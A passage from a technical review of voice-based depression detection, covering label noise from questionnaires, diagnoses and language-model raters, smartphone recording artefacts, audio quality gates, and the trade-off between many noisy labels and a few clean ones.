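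Unstructured diagnoses could be noisy labels. As a rough estimate, if Houston's clinicians were equally accurate and made mistakes independently, their agreement on 65% of patients would mean that each was right about 78% of the time. That is lower than the PHQ-9's 85% in the pooled studies, although Houston's psychiatric patients were harder to diagnose. Taking the majority view of three such clinicians would raise accuracy to about 88%.

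Majority votes remove only the mistakes that clinicians make independently, and many of their mistakes appear to be shared. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, asked 1,038 doctors in 19 countries to diagnose written cases. Pairs of doctors agreed about 55% of the time, and psychiatrists did not agree with each other significantly more than trainees did. Many doctors mistook schizophrenia for the same few other disorders. Most doctors (88%) identified the one case of depression, but a case written to meet the criteria clearly is easier to diagnose than a patient who almost meets them.

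### Diagnoses in health records

Diagnosis codes from health records are free and exist for millions of people. Tonge and Adams (2026), in *Whose Truth Is Ground Truth?*, tested these codes as training labels, using the records of 644,387 adults at American community health centres. They trained a single decision tree on each of three labels: a depression code, a PHQ-9 total of 26 or 27, and both together. All three trees used the same inputs, including age, sex, race, blood pressure, other illnesses and social circumstances.

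The codes and the questionnaires often disagreed. While 43% of patients scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, only 19% had a depression code. Even among patients who scored 26 or 27, which means they marked almost every symptom as present nearly every day, only 44.5% had a depression code.

In cross-validation, the three models had almost the same AUC, between 0.62 and 0.64, but their most influential inputs differed. In the model trained on codes, the top five were an anxiety diagnosis, being White, being unmarried, smoking and being female. In the model trained on questionnaire totals, younger age and blood pressure replaced race, smoking and sex in the top five.

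Tonge and Adams cite earlier research that may explain the influence of race. Doctors in the United States are less likely to diagnose mental health problems in Black patients than in White patients, a gap larger than differences in actual illness would predict. A model trained on these doctors' diagnostic codes learns to predict whom they diagnose, and its AUC will not reveal this bias because the test labels contain it too.

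Only 1.3% of patients scored 26 or 27, so the questionnaire label covered a small and extreme group. The study also used a single decision tree, which is a crude model. Nobody interviewed the patients, so the study can't show which label was closer to the truth. Tonge and Adams conclude that trustworthy models should include the patient's own report. The 44.5% figure supports them at least in showing that a missing code is poor evidence that a patient is well.

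### Ratings by language models

A language model can read an interview transcript and fill in a depression questionnaire on the speaker's behalf, which would let developers label thousands of recordings cheaply. In *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, Lin (2026) tested how much the ratings depend on the developer's setup. He combined 11 open models with different instructions, answer formats and scoring rules to make 880 "raters", and had each one score the same 189 interviews from DAIC-WOZ, whose participants had filled in the PHQ-8.

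The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variation in symptom scores, and stable differences between participants explained 10.5%. Many raters ranked people well, with a median AUC of 0.75. But pairs of raters that Lin drew at random from those with an AUC of at least 0.70 gave opposite screening results for 40% of participants on average.

Most of this came from raters that scored everyone too high or too low. Out of every 100 people, 30 were positive on the questionnaire, but a model with an AUC of 0.81 would flag 24 and one with an AUC of 0.80 would flag 80. Just reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed the share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points.

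A small number of good labels reduced the raters' errors. Lin used 40 participants with known PHQ-8 results to reset each rater's threshold so that the rater flagged about the right share of people. Accuracy on everyone else rose from 61% to 75%, and disagreement between raters fell from 40% to 20%. The remaining disagreement arose because the raters ranked people in different orders, which changing the thresholds cannot fix.

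Agreement between language models is also weak evidence that they are right. When Lin made every rater flag the same number of people, pairs of raters differed on 18% of participants, but a typical rater differed from the questionnaire on 24%, so the raters evidently shared some errors.

Lin's models had at most 21 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first, so the figures may not hold for the much larger models available in late 2026. The main results did recur in 86 further interviews from the same laboratory. A developer who labels data this way should check the model, its instructions and its answer format together against people with known diagnoses before using them.

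### What random label errors do to AUC

Suppose that a label's errors have nothing to do with what the classifier measures. Among people who are truly ill, those with the wrong label sound just like those with the right one, and the same holds among people who are well. The effect on AUC then follows a simple formula:

measured AUC = (1 − a − b) × true AUC + (a + b)/2

Here a is the share of labelled positives who are actually well, and b is the share of labelled negatives who are actually ill.

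The formula follows from the definition of AUC as the probability that a random labelled positive scores higher than a random labelled negative. In a share (1 − a)(1 − b) of these pairs, both labels are right, and this probability equals the true AUC. In a share ab, both labels are wrong, and it is one minus the true AUC. In the remaining pairs, one label is wrong, so both people are ill or both are well, and the probability is one half. Multiplying each probability by its share of pairs and adding the results gives the formula.

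*A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) cites a 2015 paper by Menon and colleagues for the underlying model of label error. *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) states the same relation in terms of ranking errors instead of AUC.

Suppose a perfect classifier, with a true AUC of 1, is tested on 1,000 people against a label that is 88% sensitive and 88% specific. *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*, by Kintsugi's team, cites these figures for the PHQ-9.

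| | 10% of people are ill | 40% of people are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled positive | 196 | 424 |
| Of these, actually well (a) | 108 (55%) | 72 (17%) |
| Labelled negative | 804 | 576 |
| Of these, actually ill (b) | 12 (1.5%) | 48 (8.3%) |
| Measured AUC of a perfect classifier | 0.72 | 0.87 |

Using the pooled accuracy of 85% instead of 88% gives ceilings of 0.68 and 0.84. The PHQ-9 was less accurate among Bauer and colleagues' patients, so a perfect classifier tested against it there would reach only 0.71.

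Unless the labels are perfect, measured AUC depends on how common the illness is, though researchers often treat it as independent. With noisy labels, a classifier with a true AUC of 0.80 would have a measured AUC of 0.72 in the sample where 40% of people are ill and 0.63 in the sample where 10% are. If a developer tests a model on online volunteers and then in general practice, using the PHQ-9 both times, the measured AUC can fall by 0.09 even though the model works equally well in both places.

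Random label errors harm training less than testing. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits a 2015 paper with proving that the model with the best AUC on labels with random errors also has the best AUC on clean labels. With enough examples, a model can therefore learn the right ranking even if some labels are wrong. Some training methods tolerate these errors better than others.

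### When the errors follow the voice

The formula fails when label errors are related to what the model measures, as they often are with depression. A sleepless new parent who reaches 10 on the PHQ-9 without any low mood would be wrongly labelled as depressed, and may also speak slowly and flatly. A model that has learned to detect tiredness from speech could match that wrong label and be scored as correct.

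This can lift a model above the ceiling. In Lin's main sample, 30.2% of people were positive on the PHQ-8, which performs almost identically to the PHQ-9. If the questionnaire is 85% to 88% accurate, a perfect detector of depression would score between 0.78 and 0.83 there. The best of 880 language-model raters reached 0.88. Luck played a part in that score, and the questionnaire may have been unusually accurate in this group. But a model that reads people's accounts of their symptoms would also be expected to score this high if it predicts how they fill in a form about those symptoms, even where the form gives the wrong result.

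Theory only partly covers this problem. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that a model can learn the correct ranking from labels whose errors vary from case to case, if those errors meet certain conditions. One condition is that the two possible error rates for any case add up to less than one. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026), which estimates the best achievable AUC from imperfect labels, notes that its simple noise model does not extend to arbitrary case-dependent errors.

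Kintsugi's voice tool shows how much label error can matter. Measured against the PHQ-9, the tool had a sensitivity of 71.3% and a specificity of 73.5%, in a sample where about 45% scored positive on the questionnaire. Assume again that the questionnaire is 88% sensitive and specific. Out of 1,000 people, 450 would then score positive, of whom 382 are depressed and 68 are well. The other 550 would score negative, of whom 52 are depressed and 498 are well.

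Suppose first that the voice tracks the questionnaire result, so the tool flags 71.3% of people with a positive questionnaire and 26.5% of people with a negative one, whether or not they are depressed. It then flags 286 of the 434 depressed people (272 with a positive questionnaire and 14 with a negative one), for a true sensitivity of 66%. The same calculation for people without depression gives a specificity of 68%.

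Now suppose that the voice tracks the illness, so that the tool flags depressed people at one rate and well people at another, whatever they wrote on the form. Call these rates s and f. Two equations connect them to the published results:

382s + 68f = 321 (flagged people with a positive questionnaire)

52s + 498f = 146 (flagged people with a negative questionnaire)

The solution is s = 0.80 and f = 0.21, which gives a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 79%. The tool would then be considerably more accurate than its published figures indicate, because many of its apparent errors would be errors in the questionnaire.

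So the same published results fit both a tool that misses a third of depressed people and one that misses a fifth. With the pooled PHQ-9 accuracy of 85%, the gap is wider, at 65% and 67% against 84% and 81%. The tool's true performance could lie anywhere between these cases, or be worse than both if the tool mainly responds to something like tiredness that produces false positives on the questionnaire. The developer cannot determine the true performance by collecting more recordings with PHQ-9 labels.

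### Interviewing a subsample

To find out, the developer has to give some participants a clinical interview. The developer can choose them efficiently by dividing all participants into four groups according to their two test results and drawing people at random from each group. Choosing at random from all participants would also work, but it would waste interviews on people for whom both explanations predict nearly the same result.

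| Questionnaire | Voice tool | People per 1,000 | Depressed, if the voice tracks the questionnaire | Depressed, if the voice tracks the illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 321 | 85% | 96% |
| Positive | Negative | 129 | 85% | 58% |
| Negative | Positive | 146 | 9% | 29% |
| Negative | Negative | 404 | 9% | 3% |

The two groups whose questionnaire and voice tool results conflict are the most informative. Clinicians who interview 50 people who were positive on the questionnaire and negative on the voice tool should find about 8 who are well if the voice tool tracks the questionnaire, and about 21 if it tracks the illness. Fifty interviews in each of the four groups, 200 in all, would be enough to tell these explanations apart.

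The developer must then weight the results, because the groups are of different sizes. Each of the 50 people interviewed from the largest group represents about eight participants, and each of the 50 from the smallest represents between two and three. Leaving out the weights can badly distort the result. Suppose a team interviews all 450 people with a positive questionnaire and one in ten of the 550 with a negative one. It finds 382 depressed people in the first group and about 5 in the second. Without weights, the questionnaire appears to have detected 99% of cases. Counting each of the 5 ten times corrects the figure to 88%. Negeri and colleagues applied weights like these to studies that required weighting but had been analysed without it.

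Estimating sensitivity precisely takes more interviews than choosing between two explanations. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* shows how unreliable small samples are: half of the 100 studies in its pooled data had 28 or fewer people with major depression, and the cutoff that looked best in an individual study ranged from 3 to 18. If a test catches 24 of 28 cases, its true sensitivity could plausibly be between about 69% and 94%. With 100 cases, the margin is still about seven points either way. Much of the uncertainty in a weighted sample comes from people who were negative on both tests. One extra case among 50 interviews in that group lowers the estimated sensitivity by one or two points, so developers who need a precise figure should interview more people from that group.

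Several details of the interviews affect whether the result is worth having:

- Clinicians should use a semistructured interview such as the SCID-5, since a scripted one would add false diagnoses of its own.
- They should not know the questionnaire total or the voice result.
- The recording, the questionnaire and the interview should take place on the same day or within a few days, before the person's condition changes.
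- A second clinician should interview some of the participants again separately, so that the developer can report how far the reference standard itself agrees.
- The developer should record who refused an interview in each group.

The developer should also keep the interviewed people out of the training data and draw them from the population that will use the tool. If the sample is online volunteers, the error rates measured for the voice tool and the questionnaire may differ in other groups. For example, the PHQ-9 alone missed more than twice as large a share of depressed people among former inpatients as in the pooled studies.

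## Recording on phones whose hardware and surroundings vary

A model has to learn from the recorded sound, whatever label the developer chooses. The room, the microphone and several layers of phone software each change the voice in a recording. When people record themselves, these changes differ between participants. A clinic can keep most of them constant, although clinic rooms are often noisy too.

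### From the mouth to the microphone

A voice weakens by about 6 decibels each time the distance from the mouth doubles, while the background noise stays the same. Awan, Bensoussan and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of recording instrumentation on measurements of voice in sentence contexts*, tested how this affects recordings made on two phones and two tablets. They played recordings of 24 people, with voices from healthy to severely hoarse, through the mouth of a dummy head, so that every device received the same sentences. The phones' microphones were 2.5 cm from the mouth, as in a phone call, and the tablets were 30 or 45 cm away. The team recorded in a soundproof booth, then added noise from three examination rooms at a voice clinic.

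The dummy's voice measured 67 dB at 30 cm, and the noisiest examination room had a background level of 59 dB. The signal-to-noise ratio, the margin of the voice over the background, was therefore about 8 dB for a tablet at 30 cm and less than 5 dB for one at 45 cm. It would be roughly 30 dB for a phone held to the ear. *Continuous-Speech Parkinson's Disease Detection Using Acoustic and Inharmonicity Features* (2026) reports an average of 24.3 dB for one research corpus. People who read a prompt from the screen while they talk probably hold the phone at arm's length, so their recordings are likely to be more like the tablet's than like those from a phone held to the ear.

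Echo also gets worse as the speaker moves away from the phone, because the direct voice fades while the echo stays about equally loud throughout the room. Echo fills short pauses and blurs the ends of syllables. Miley, Schaeffler and colleagues (2019), in *Secure account-based data capture with smartphone*, note that few clinical rooms suit recording because sparse furniture and bare floors produce echo. When participants record at home, researchers can only give instructions. *Collection and Analysis of Repeated Speech Samples* describes a study that advised 45 women to record in a quiet room without tiles but did not report whether they did.

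### Inside the phone

Microphones respond more strongly to some frequencies than to others. Awan and colleagues tested two phones, and both boosted sound by 2 or 3 dB around 2,500 Hz and emphasised frequencies above 7,000 Hz. This changes the balance between low and high frequencies, which researchers use as a measure of voice quality. In the experiment, the choice of device shifted this balance strongly, while room noise hardly affected it.

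Many phones apply automatic gain control, which turns up quiet passages and turns down loud ones. If depressed people speak with less variation in loudness, gain control can hide that difference. Even without gain control, loudness is hard to interpret. *Collecting Prosody in the Wild* (2026), which tested a protocol for recording speech on smartphones, attributes the wide spread of loudness in its recordings to both the speakers and the recording conditions. In a clinic, staff can fix the gain and measure the distance to the microphone.

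Noise suppression estimates the background sound and subtracts it, sometimes along with breaths and the faint ends of words. Miley and colleagues asked six depressed and six healthy people to speak into a phone and a studio microphone at the same time, both 20 cm away. In a subset of the recordings, the phone's signal-to-noise ratio was on average 0.5 dB higher than the microphone's, which they regard as a possible advantage in clinical rooms. But this doesn't prove that the phone preserved the voice better, since noise suppression would also raise the ratio.

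The pilot's main finding was that the depressed group more often let out a very quiet hiss of air just before releasing a "p", "t" or "k". The hiss occurred in 48 of 120 such consonants from the depressed group and 28 of 119 from the healthy group. The statistical test treated all 239 consonants as independent although they came from only 12 people, so one or two unusual speakers could explain the difference. If the finding holds up, noise suppression could remove the hiss that researchers need to detect.

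Compression shrinks files by discarding details that listeners rarely notice. Ordinary phone calls lose much more, because telephone lines carry only frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 Hz, according to *Pre-trained Convolutional Neural Networks Identify Parkinson's Disease from Spectrogram Images of Voice*. A man's voice may vibrate at 120 Hz, below that range, but software can still work out its pitch from the spacing of the higher harmonics. It cannot recover most of the hiss in an "s", which lies above the range.

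### Why converting to 16 kHz restores nothing

Developers usually convert all recordings to the same sampling rate, the number of sound measurements per second. Mazur and colleagues used 16 kHz, or 16,000 measurements per second, and describe the conversion as a way of "preserving consistent audio quality". Kintsugi's newer, publicly released model also takes audio at 16 kHz.

A recording can represent frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, so a 16 kHz file covers frequencies up to 8,000 Hz. Converting a 44.1 kHz studio recording to 16 kHz removes everything above that limit. Converting an 8 kHz telephone recording to 16 kHz adds samples, but the software calculates them from the existing ones, so the range from 4,000 to 8,000 Hz stays empty. Both files then work with the same model, though only the studio recording contains the full sound of an "s". Conversion also cannot undo echo,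 gain control or noise suppression. The empty range shows which recordings came through a telephone, and a model could use that as a shortcut.

### Which measurements survive

Jannetts, Schaeffler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing voice health using smartphones*, recorded 22 people with healthy voices on four phones and a studio microphone at the same time. When participants read a passage aloud, the phones' average pitch was off by less than 2 Hz, with a random error of about 5 Hz in either direction. That is accurate enough for most purposes, but the random errors in jitter and shimmer were too large for reliable use.

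Jitter is the variation in length from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next, and shimmer is the equivalent variation in strength. Average pitch is robust because it combines hundreds of vibrations, so small errors cancel out, but jitter depends on the differences between neighbouring vibrations. In a voice at 120 Hz, each vibration lasts 8.3 milliseconds, and a jitter of 0.5% is a difference of about 0.04 milliseconds. The measurements in a 16 kHz file are 0.06 milliseconds apart, so software has to estimate a difference smaller than the gap between measurements, and a little noise can easily obscure it.

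Noise also tends to make voices seem less healthy. *Assessment of Two Audio-Recording Methods for Remote Collection of Vocal Biomarkers Indicative*, a study of smokers' voices, found more shimmer and relatively more noise in interviews recorded on phones than in those recorded on an audio recorder. It warns that a single phone measurement could wrongly suggest an unhealthy voice.

In an earlier experiment by Awan's team, *Validity of Acoustic Measures Obtained Using Various Recording Methods* (2024), jitter and shimmer from phones correlated highly with the laboratory microphone's values. This seems to contradict Jannetts and colleagues, but the results probably differ because the studies used different voices and statistics. Awan's team used sustained vowels from voices of widely varying quality, and when voices differ that much, even a fairly inaccurate device can rank them correctly. Jannetts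 and colleagues measured the size of the error in healthy voices, which is more relevant to depression, where differences between speakers are likely to be subtle. Awan and colleagues also consider jitter and shimmer invalid for whole sentences, so a developer who collects free speech shouldn't rely on them even with a studio microphone.

The 2025 experiment tested measures that work in sentences. The table shows their average correlation with the laboratory microphone's measurements across the four noise conditions, for the sentence "We were away a year ago".

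| Measure | iPhone at 2.5 cm | iPad at 45 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch, from the repeating pattern of the sound wave | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Pitch, from the cepstrum (a transformed spectrum) | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| Cepstral peak prominence, which falls in breathy or hoarse voices | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Balance of frequencies below and above 4,000 Hz | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The choice of software therefore matters as much as the choice of phone. In the noisiest room, the cepstral method gave 15 of the 24 speakers a pitch close to 450 Hz, the highest value it could return. Errors that cluster at the edge of the allowed range are easy to find, and developers should check every measurement for them.

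High correlations with a studio microphone can also hide errors that matter when a dataset is recorded on many devices. Suppose one phone adds 3 dB to everyone's frequency balance and another subtracts 3 dB. Each phone's measurements correlate perfectly with the studio microphone's, but two people with identical voices, recorded on different phones, appear 6 dB apart. In a clinic with one microphone, the error is the same for everyone and does little harm. Awan and colleagues tested only one unit of each device, so the variation between two phones of the same model remains unknown.

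Differences in phones and surroundings affect measures of timing less than measures of tone. Almost any phone would capture the slower reading of depressed patients in the Androids Corpus, for instance. *Smartphone automated motor and speech analysis for early detection of Alzheimer's disease* cites a study of 108 people, most of them with motor neurone disease, who repeated syllables rapidly into smartphones. The rates calculated by software correlated at 0.98 with human annotations. Pauses are harder to measure reliably because background noise and echo can hide where speech stops.

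Developers can estimate how much microphone differences affect their model without buying phones. *Towards Microphone-Invariant Speech Representations for Transformer-Based Voice Disorder Detection* (2026) uses measured microphone responses from 20 smartphone models by ten manufacturers. A developer can apply each response to clean clinical recordings so that they sound as if that phone had recorded them, then compare the model's scores for the same speech across phones. This method simulates the microphone but not gain control or noise suppression, which react to the sound as it changes.

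Recordings from daily life can carry more information about a person's health than laboratory recordings. *Effects of Recording Condition and Number of Monitored Days on Discriminative Power* (2024) compared the two in patients whose vocal folds were damaged by heavy voice use. Models separated patients from controls much better with data from daily life, and one measure that differed strongly between the groups in daily life did not differ in the laboratory. The researchers used a neck sensor that picks up vibrations through the skin and largely avoids room noise, so their result supports recording people in daily life but doesn't support using poor-quality recordings.

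### Depression detection on many phones

In *Noise and reverberation effects on depression detection from speech*, Mitra, Tsiartas and Shriberg (2016) studied how noise and echo affect depression prediction. In *Depression Detection from Short Utterances via Diverse Smartphones in Natural Environmental Conditions*, Huang, Epps and colleagues (2018) moved to real phone recordings. Their data consisted of 16 hours of speech from 887 people, or about 65 seconds per person, with PHQ-9 labels. The phones came from 28 manufacturers, and the backgrounds included offices, restaurants and televisions.

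The team's two most helpful steps were setting a strict threshold on its speech detector, which kept only stretches that clearly contained speech, and normalising the measurements within groups, such as recordings from the same phone manufacturer or of the same speaking task. Normalising usually means subtracting the group's average and dividing by its spread. This removes the constant 3 dB shift in the earlier example, but it can also remove real signs of illness. If the owners of one make of phone are more depressed on average, subtracting the group's average hides part of that difference.

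Huang and colleagues conclude that, with these steps, phone recordings gave F1 scores as good as or better than those from long, clean recordings made in one place. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, so it depends on the proportion of participants who are depressed. Comparing F1 scores between datasets is therefore unreliable.

The detailed results are modest. *Speech Landmark Bigrams for Depression Detection from Naturalistic Smartphone Speech*, a follow-up by Huang, Epps and Joachim, reports that the 2018 method identified 19 of 35 depressed people in the test set and wrongly flagged 36 of the 157 others, for an F1 of 0.42. Huang, Epps and Joachim replaced that method's acoustic measurements with "landmarks", which mark events such as the start of vocal-fold vibration or a burst of noise, and analysed which landmarks followed each other. The new method identified 25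 of the 35 and wrongly flagged 31, raising F1 to 0.55. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the new method's F1 would be about 0.75 if half the test set were depressed.

Landmarks depend on the order of events more than on exact tone, which may make them less sensitive to the microphone. But most of the gain came from choosing different landmarks for each speaking task. With the same landmarks for every task, F1 was only 0.43. The improvement was six more depressed people identified, so it needs confirmation in a larger sample. Later systems such as Kintsugi's rely instead on large networks that other developers had trained on varied speech.

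### Sensors and cameras

A more basic problem is that some phones lack certain sensors. Leimhofer, Petrovic and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Platform Availability of Smartphone Sensors for Depression Indication Systems*, searched a database of phone specifications from 2014 to 2024. Nearly all models had GPS, a microphone and an accelerometer, which measures movement. Every iPhone released since 2018 has a barometer, which can help detect stair climbing. Among Android models released in 2024, only 31% had a barometer and 71% had a dedicated step counter.

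Cheaper phones have fewer sensors. Of Germany's five best-selling phones in September 2024, the cheapest, a Samsung Galaxy A55, had neither a barometer nor a step counter. A classifier could therefore use a missing sensor to predict the label, just as it could use a cheap microphone. Leimhofer and colleagues counted phone models rather than phones in use. They also did not assess signal quality, and two phones that both have an accelerometer may still produce different data.

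Passive data also have gaps, for example when the battery runs out, the user withdraws permission or the operating system closes the app. A gap can look like a symptom if software fills in missing locations with the last known one. If a phone's battery runs out at home on Friday evening and the phone stays off all weekend, the user will appear not to have left the house. Developers should store "no data" separately from "no movement", and record the operating system and phone model with every entry. A research team can avoid hardware differences by lending every participant the same phone model, but the data will still have gaps.

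Even with a single phone model and clear instructions, many recordings can fail. *Assessing Mental Health and Emotional States by Using Smartphone Photoplethysmography–Based Digital Pulse* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied students and staff at a Chinese university, who rested an arm on a table and held a finger over the camera of a Xiaomi phone for four minutes at a time. The camera detects the pulse from small changes in skin colour. The team discarded 100 of the 766 recordings (13%), mostly because the signal was too poor to find the peaks and troughs of the pulse. Further exclusions left 496 recordings from 91 people. People with severe depressive symptoms were among those excluded, so the study can't show how well the method works for them.

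The phone camera's automatic exposure seemed to smooth the pulse wave. Measures of the wave's timing agreed better with a medical finger sensor than a measure of its shape did. Phone cameras also take only 10 to 60 images a second, at an unsteady rate, while medical devices can take up to 1,000 measurements a second.

### Building a quality gate

A quality gate checks each recording before the model scores it. It should run while the person is still holding the phone, because they can't easily record again later. The same gate should check clinical recordings too.

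1. **Record with as little processing as possible.** Android and iOS both offer apps a mode that reduces gain control and noise suppression, although support varies between Android phones. The app should save the uncompressed file and note the phone model and settings.
2. **Measure the length of the speech, not the file.** A speech detector removes silences and adds up the rest. The model card for Kintsugi's released model, *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*, recommends at least 30 seconds after this step.
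3. **Check for overload.** If many measurements sit at the maximum value, the sound was too loud for the microphone, and the tops of the waves are missing.
4. **Estimate the signal-to-noise ratio.** Software compares the average power during speech with the power during pauses.
5. **Predict the overall quality.** A program such as *NISQA* (2021), which its developers trained and tested on 81 speech datasets, estimates how listeners would rate the recording from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). It also scores noisiness, coloration (a distorted tone), discontinuity (gaps and glitches) and loudness.
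6. **Ask for another recording and explain why.** "Move closer to the phone" or "Please turn off the television" is more useful than "Recording failed". After two or three attempts, the app should return an indeterminate result.

The signal-to-noise ratio in step 4 follows from the two powers:

signal-to-noise ratio in dB = 10 × log₁₀((speech power − pause power) / pause power)

If the power during speech is 100 times the power during pauses, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 20 dB. Noise suppression can inflate this ratio by silencing the pauses, and gain control can lower it by amplifying them. A predicted quality score helps catch such cases. However, *NISQA* is designed for problems in phone and internet calls, so it can give a high score to a recording that sounds pleasant but lacks the details a depression model needs. It might also give low scores to hoarse or very quiet voices, so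 developers should test it on good recordings of such speakers.

### Comparing accuracy on clean and poor audio

The cutoffs for a gate should come from evidence about the model's accuracy. Abramenko and colleagues report no results by audio quality, and the model card warns that accuracy may fall in noise or outside "controlled environments", even though participants supplied the training data from their own devices. Kintsugi also released *dam-dataset*, a file that anyone can use to check how accuracy varies with audio quality. It contains no audio, but it lists the model's score, the PHQ-9 answers, age, sex, ethnicity and income for 15,147 recordings from the validation and test sets. It also has five predicted quality scores, whose names match the five outputs of *NISQA*. According to the file's description, clinicians administered some of the questionnaires, which the paper does not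 mention.

A developer could use the file as follows:

1. Choose the model's threshold for a positive result on the validation recordings, then leave it unchanged.
2. Sort the validation recordings by overall predicted quality (the column "mos_pred") and note the values that divide them into quarters.
3. Use the same values to divide the test recordings, then calculate AUC, sensitivity and specificity in each group.
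4. Calculate the uncertainty by resampling people rather than recordings, because some people recorded more than once.
5. Repeat the comparison for the noise score, "noi_pred". In *NISQA*, a higher score means less noise.

Each quarter of the test set would contain about 1,750 recordings. If roughly 40% are positive on the PHQ-9, chance would rarely produce a difference in AUC of more than about 0.04 between the quarters with the best and worst audio. A larger fall would suggest that poor audio makes the model worse at ranking people. If AUC stays level while sensitivity falls and specificity rises, poor audio is lowering everyone's scores, and changing the threshold may be enough to correct this.

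People with poor audio may also be older, have lower incomes or be more severely depressed, and any of these could affect accuracy. Comparing people with similar PHQ-9 totals, ages and incomes reduces this problem. A stronger test is to add noise or echo to clean recordings in measured steps and score every version, so that only the audio changes. Kintsugi's model is public, so outsiders can run this test on their own recordings, though not on Kintsugi's.

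### Who a strict gate excludes

Filtering out recordings can raise a tool's published accuracy while making the tool less useful. The Kintsugi study rejected 31% of otherwise eligible people for unusable audio and reported accuracy only for the rest. Every recording in the larger dataset lasted at least 30 seconds, but the released file leaves out 5,736 of the 20,883 validation and test recordings (27%) because they contained less than 30 seconds of speech. Like the earlier tool's 25-second minimum, this rule may exclude some of the people the tool is meant to find.

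The released figures allow a rough estimate of the average PHQ-9 total for the missing recordings. The full test set has 9,810 recordings with an average total of 8.8, and the file contains 7,034 of them. If those averaged 8.6, for example, the 2,776 missing ones would average (9,810 × 8.8 − 7,034 × 8.6) / 2,776, or about 9.3. Anyone with the file can substitute the real average. Because the published average is rounded, the result is uncertain by about 0.2 points, and by more if that average was calculated across people rather than recordings.

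Short recordings don't seem to explain the earlier tool's errors among people who passed its 25-second minimum. In the supplement by Mazur and colleagues, the people it missed spoke for an average of 53.8 seconds and those it wrongly flagged for 56.3, compared with 55.0 for the whole evaluation group. If short speech were the main cause, both figures should be below the group average. Developers could therefore test whether a lower minimum would include more people without much loss of accuracy.

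Noise limits can exclude people with cheap phones, crowded homes or quiet voices. Suppose a noise check accepts 90% of recordings from one group and 70% from another, and the model detects 80% of the depressed people it scores in both. Of every 100 depressed people in each group who try the test, it detects 72 in the first and 56 in the second, even though its published sensitivity, which covers only accepted recordings, is the same for both. If half of the people rejected pass on a second attempt, the figures rise to 76 and 68.

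Developers should therefore report the share of recordings that pass the quality check by age, sex, income and phone model, and give sensitivity both for everyone who tried to record and for those whose recordings passed. Using the income and ethnicity columns in Kintsugi's file, researchers can count how many people in each group a given quality cutoff would reject. Where pass rates differ widely, a clinic can offer a quiet room and a standard microphone to people whose own recordings fail.

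## Training on many noisy examples or few clean ones

A SCID-5 interview takes far longer than a PHQ-9 questionnaire, so a developer with a fixed budget can collect many recordings with noisy labels or a few with clean ones. The larger dataset usually produces the better classifier if the label errors are random, but extra recordings don't help if the errors follow a pattern that shows in the voice.

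### What random errors cost

In the simplest case, chance flips every label with the same probability r, whoever the person is. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains the standard result for this case, which dates from 1988. A model with a true error rate of e disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of

r + (1 − 2r) × e

The model and the label disagree when the model is right and the label is flipped, with probability r(1 − e), or when the model is wrong and the label is correct, with probability (1 − r)e. The total probability of disagreement is therefore r(1 − e) + (1 − r)e.

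Suppose one model misclassifies 20% of people and another misclassifies 30%. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, the models disagree with the labels for 32% and 38% of people. The better model still has the lower measured error rate, which is why training on noisy labels can work, but the gap between the models shrinks from 10 percentage points to 6. Chance variation in a measured error rate falls only with the square root of the number of people, so detecting a gap 0.6 times as wide takes 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many people. In general, if a fraction r of the labels is flipped, the number of people needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2r)².

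| Share of labels flipped | Data needed, compared with clean labels |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 15% | 2.0 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |

In the pooled studies, the PHQ-9 misclassified about 15% of people with depression and 15% of those without. If those errors were random, one perfect label would be worth about two PHQ-9 labels. An interview costs much more than two questionnaires, so the questionnaire would be better value for training alone. Unstructured diagnoses could be the worst value. If clinicians are right about 78% of the time, a rough estimate from the Houston site, a developer needs more than three of their labels to replace one perfect label.

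Collecting several labels for each person doesn't reduce the total number of labels needed. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) compares gathering more noisy examples with cleaning each example's label by majority vote. The two approaches need almost the same number of labels, with a slight advantage for gathering more examples. In speech research, more examples also add new voices.

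The calculation assumes that every label has the same chance of being wrong, that errors are independent, and that r is below one half. The guarantee also requires that the right model is among those the developer searches, and that training finds the model with the fewest disagreements with the labels, which nobody can ensure for a large neural network. The factor of 2.8 is therefore a guide to how the number of examples needed grows with label noise, rather than a forecast for a particular dataset.

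### Errors that more data cannot repair

Suppose that 60% of people who are exhausted but not depressed score 10 or more on the PHQ-9 and are therefore labelled depressed, and that their voices sound alike. A model trained on a small dataset will be uncertain about these voices, while one trained on a very large dataset will confidently classify them as depressed. More data brings the model's predictions closer to the questionnaire labels, which are wrong for most of this group.

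If only 40% of them scored 10 or more, most labels would still be right, and a model could learn the correct answer from a large enough dataset. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* proves a general version of this for errors that depend on the example but not on its true class. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) similarly found that networks could learn to recognise handwritten digits despite lopsided errors, as long as the correct label remained the most common by at least a small margin.

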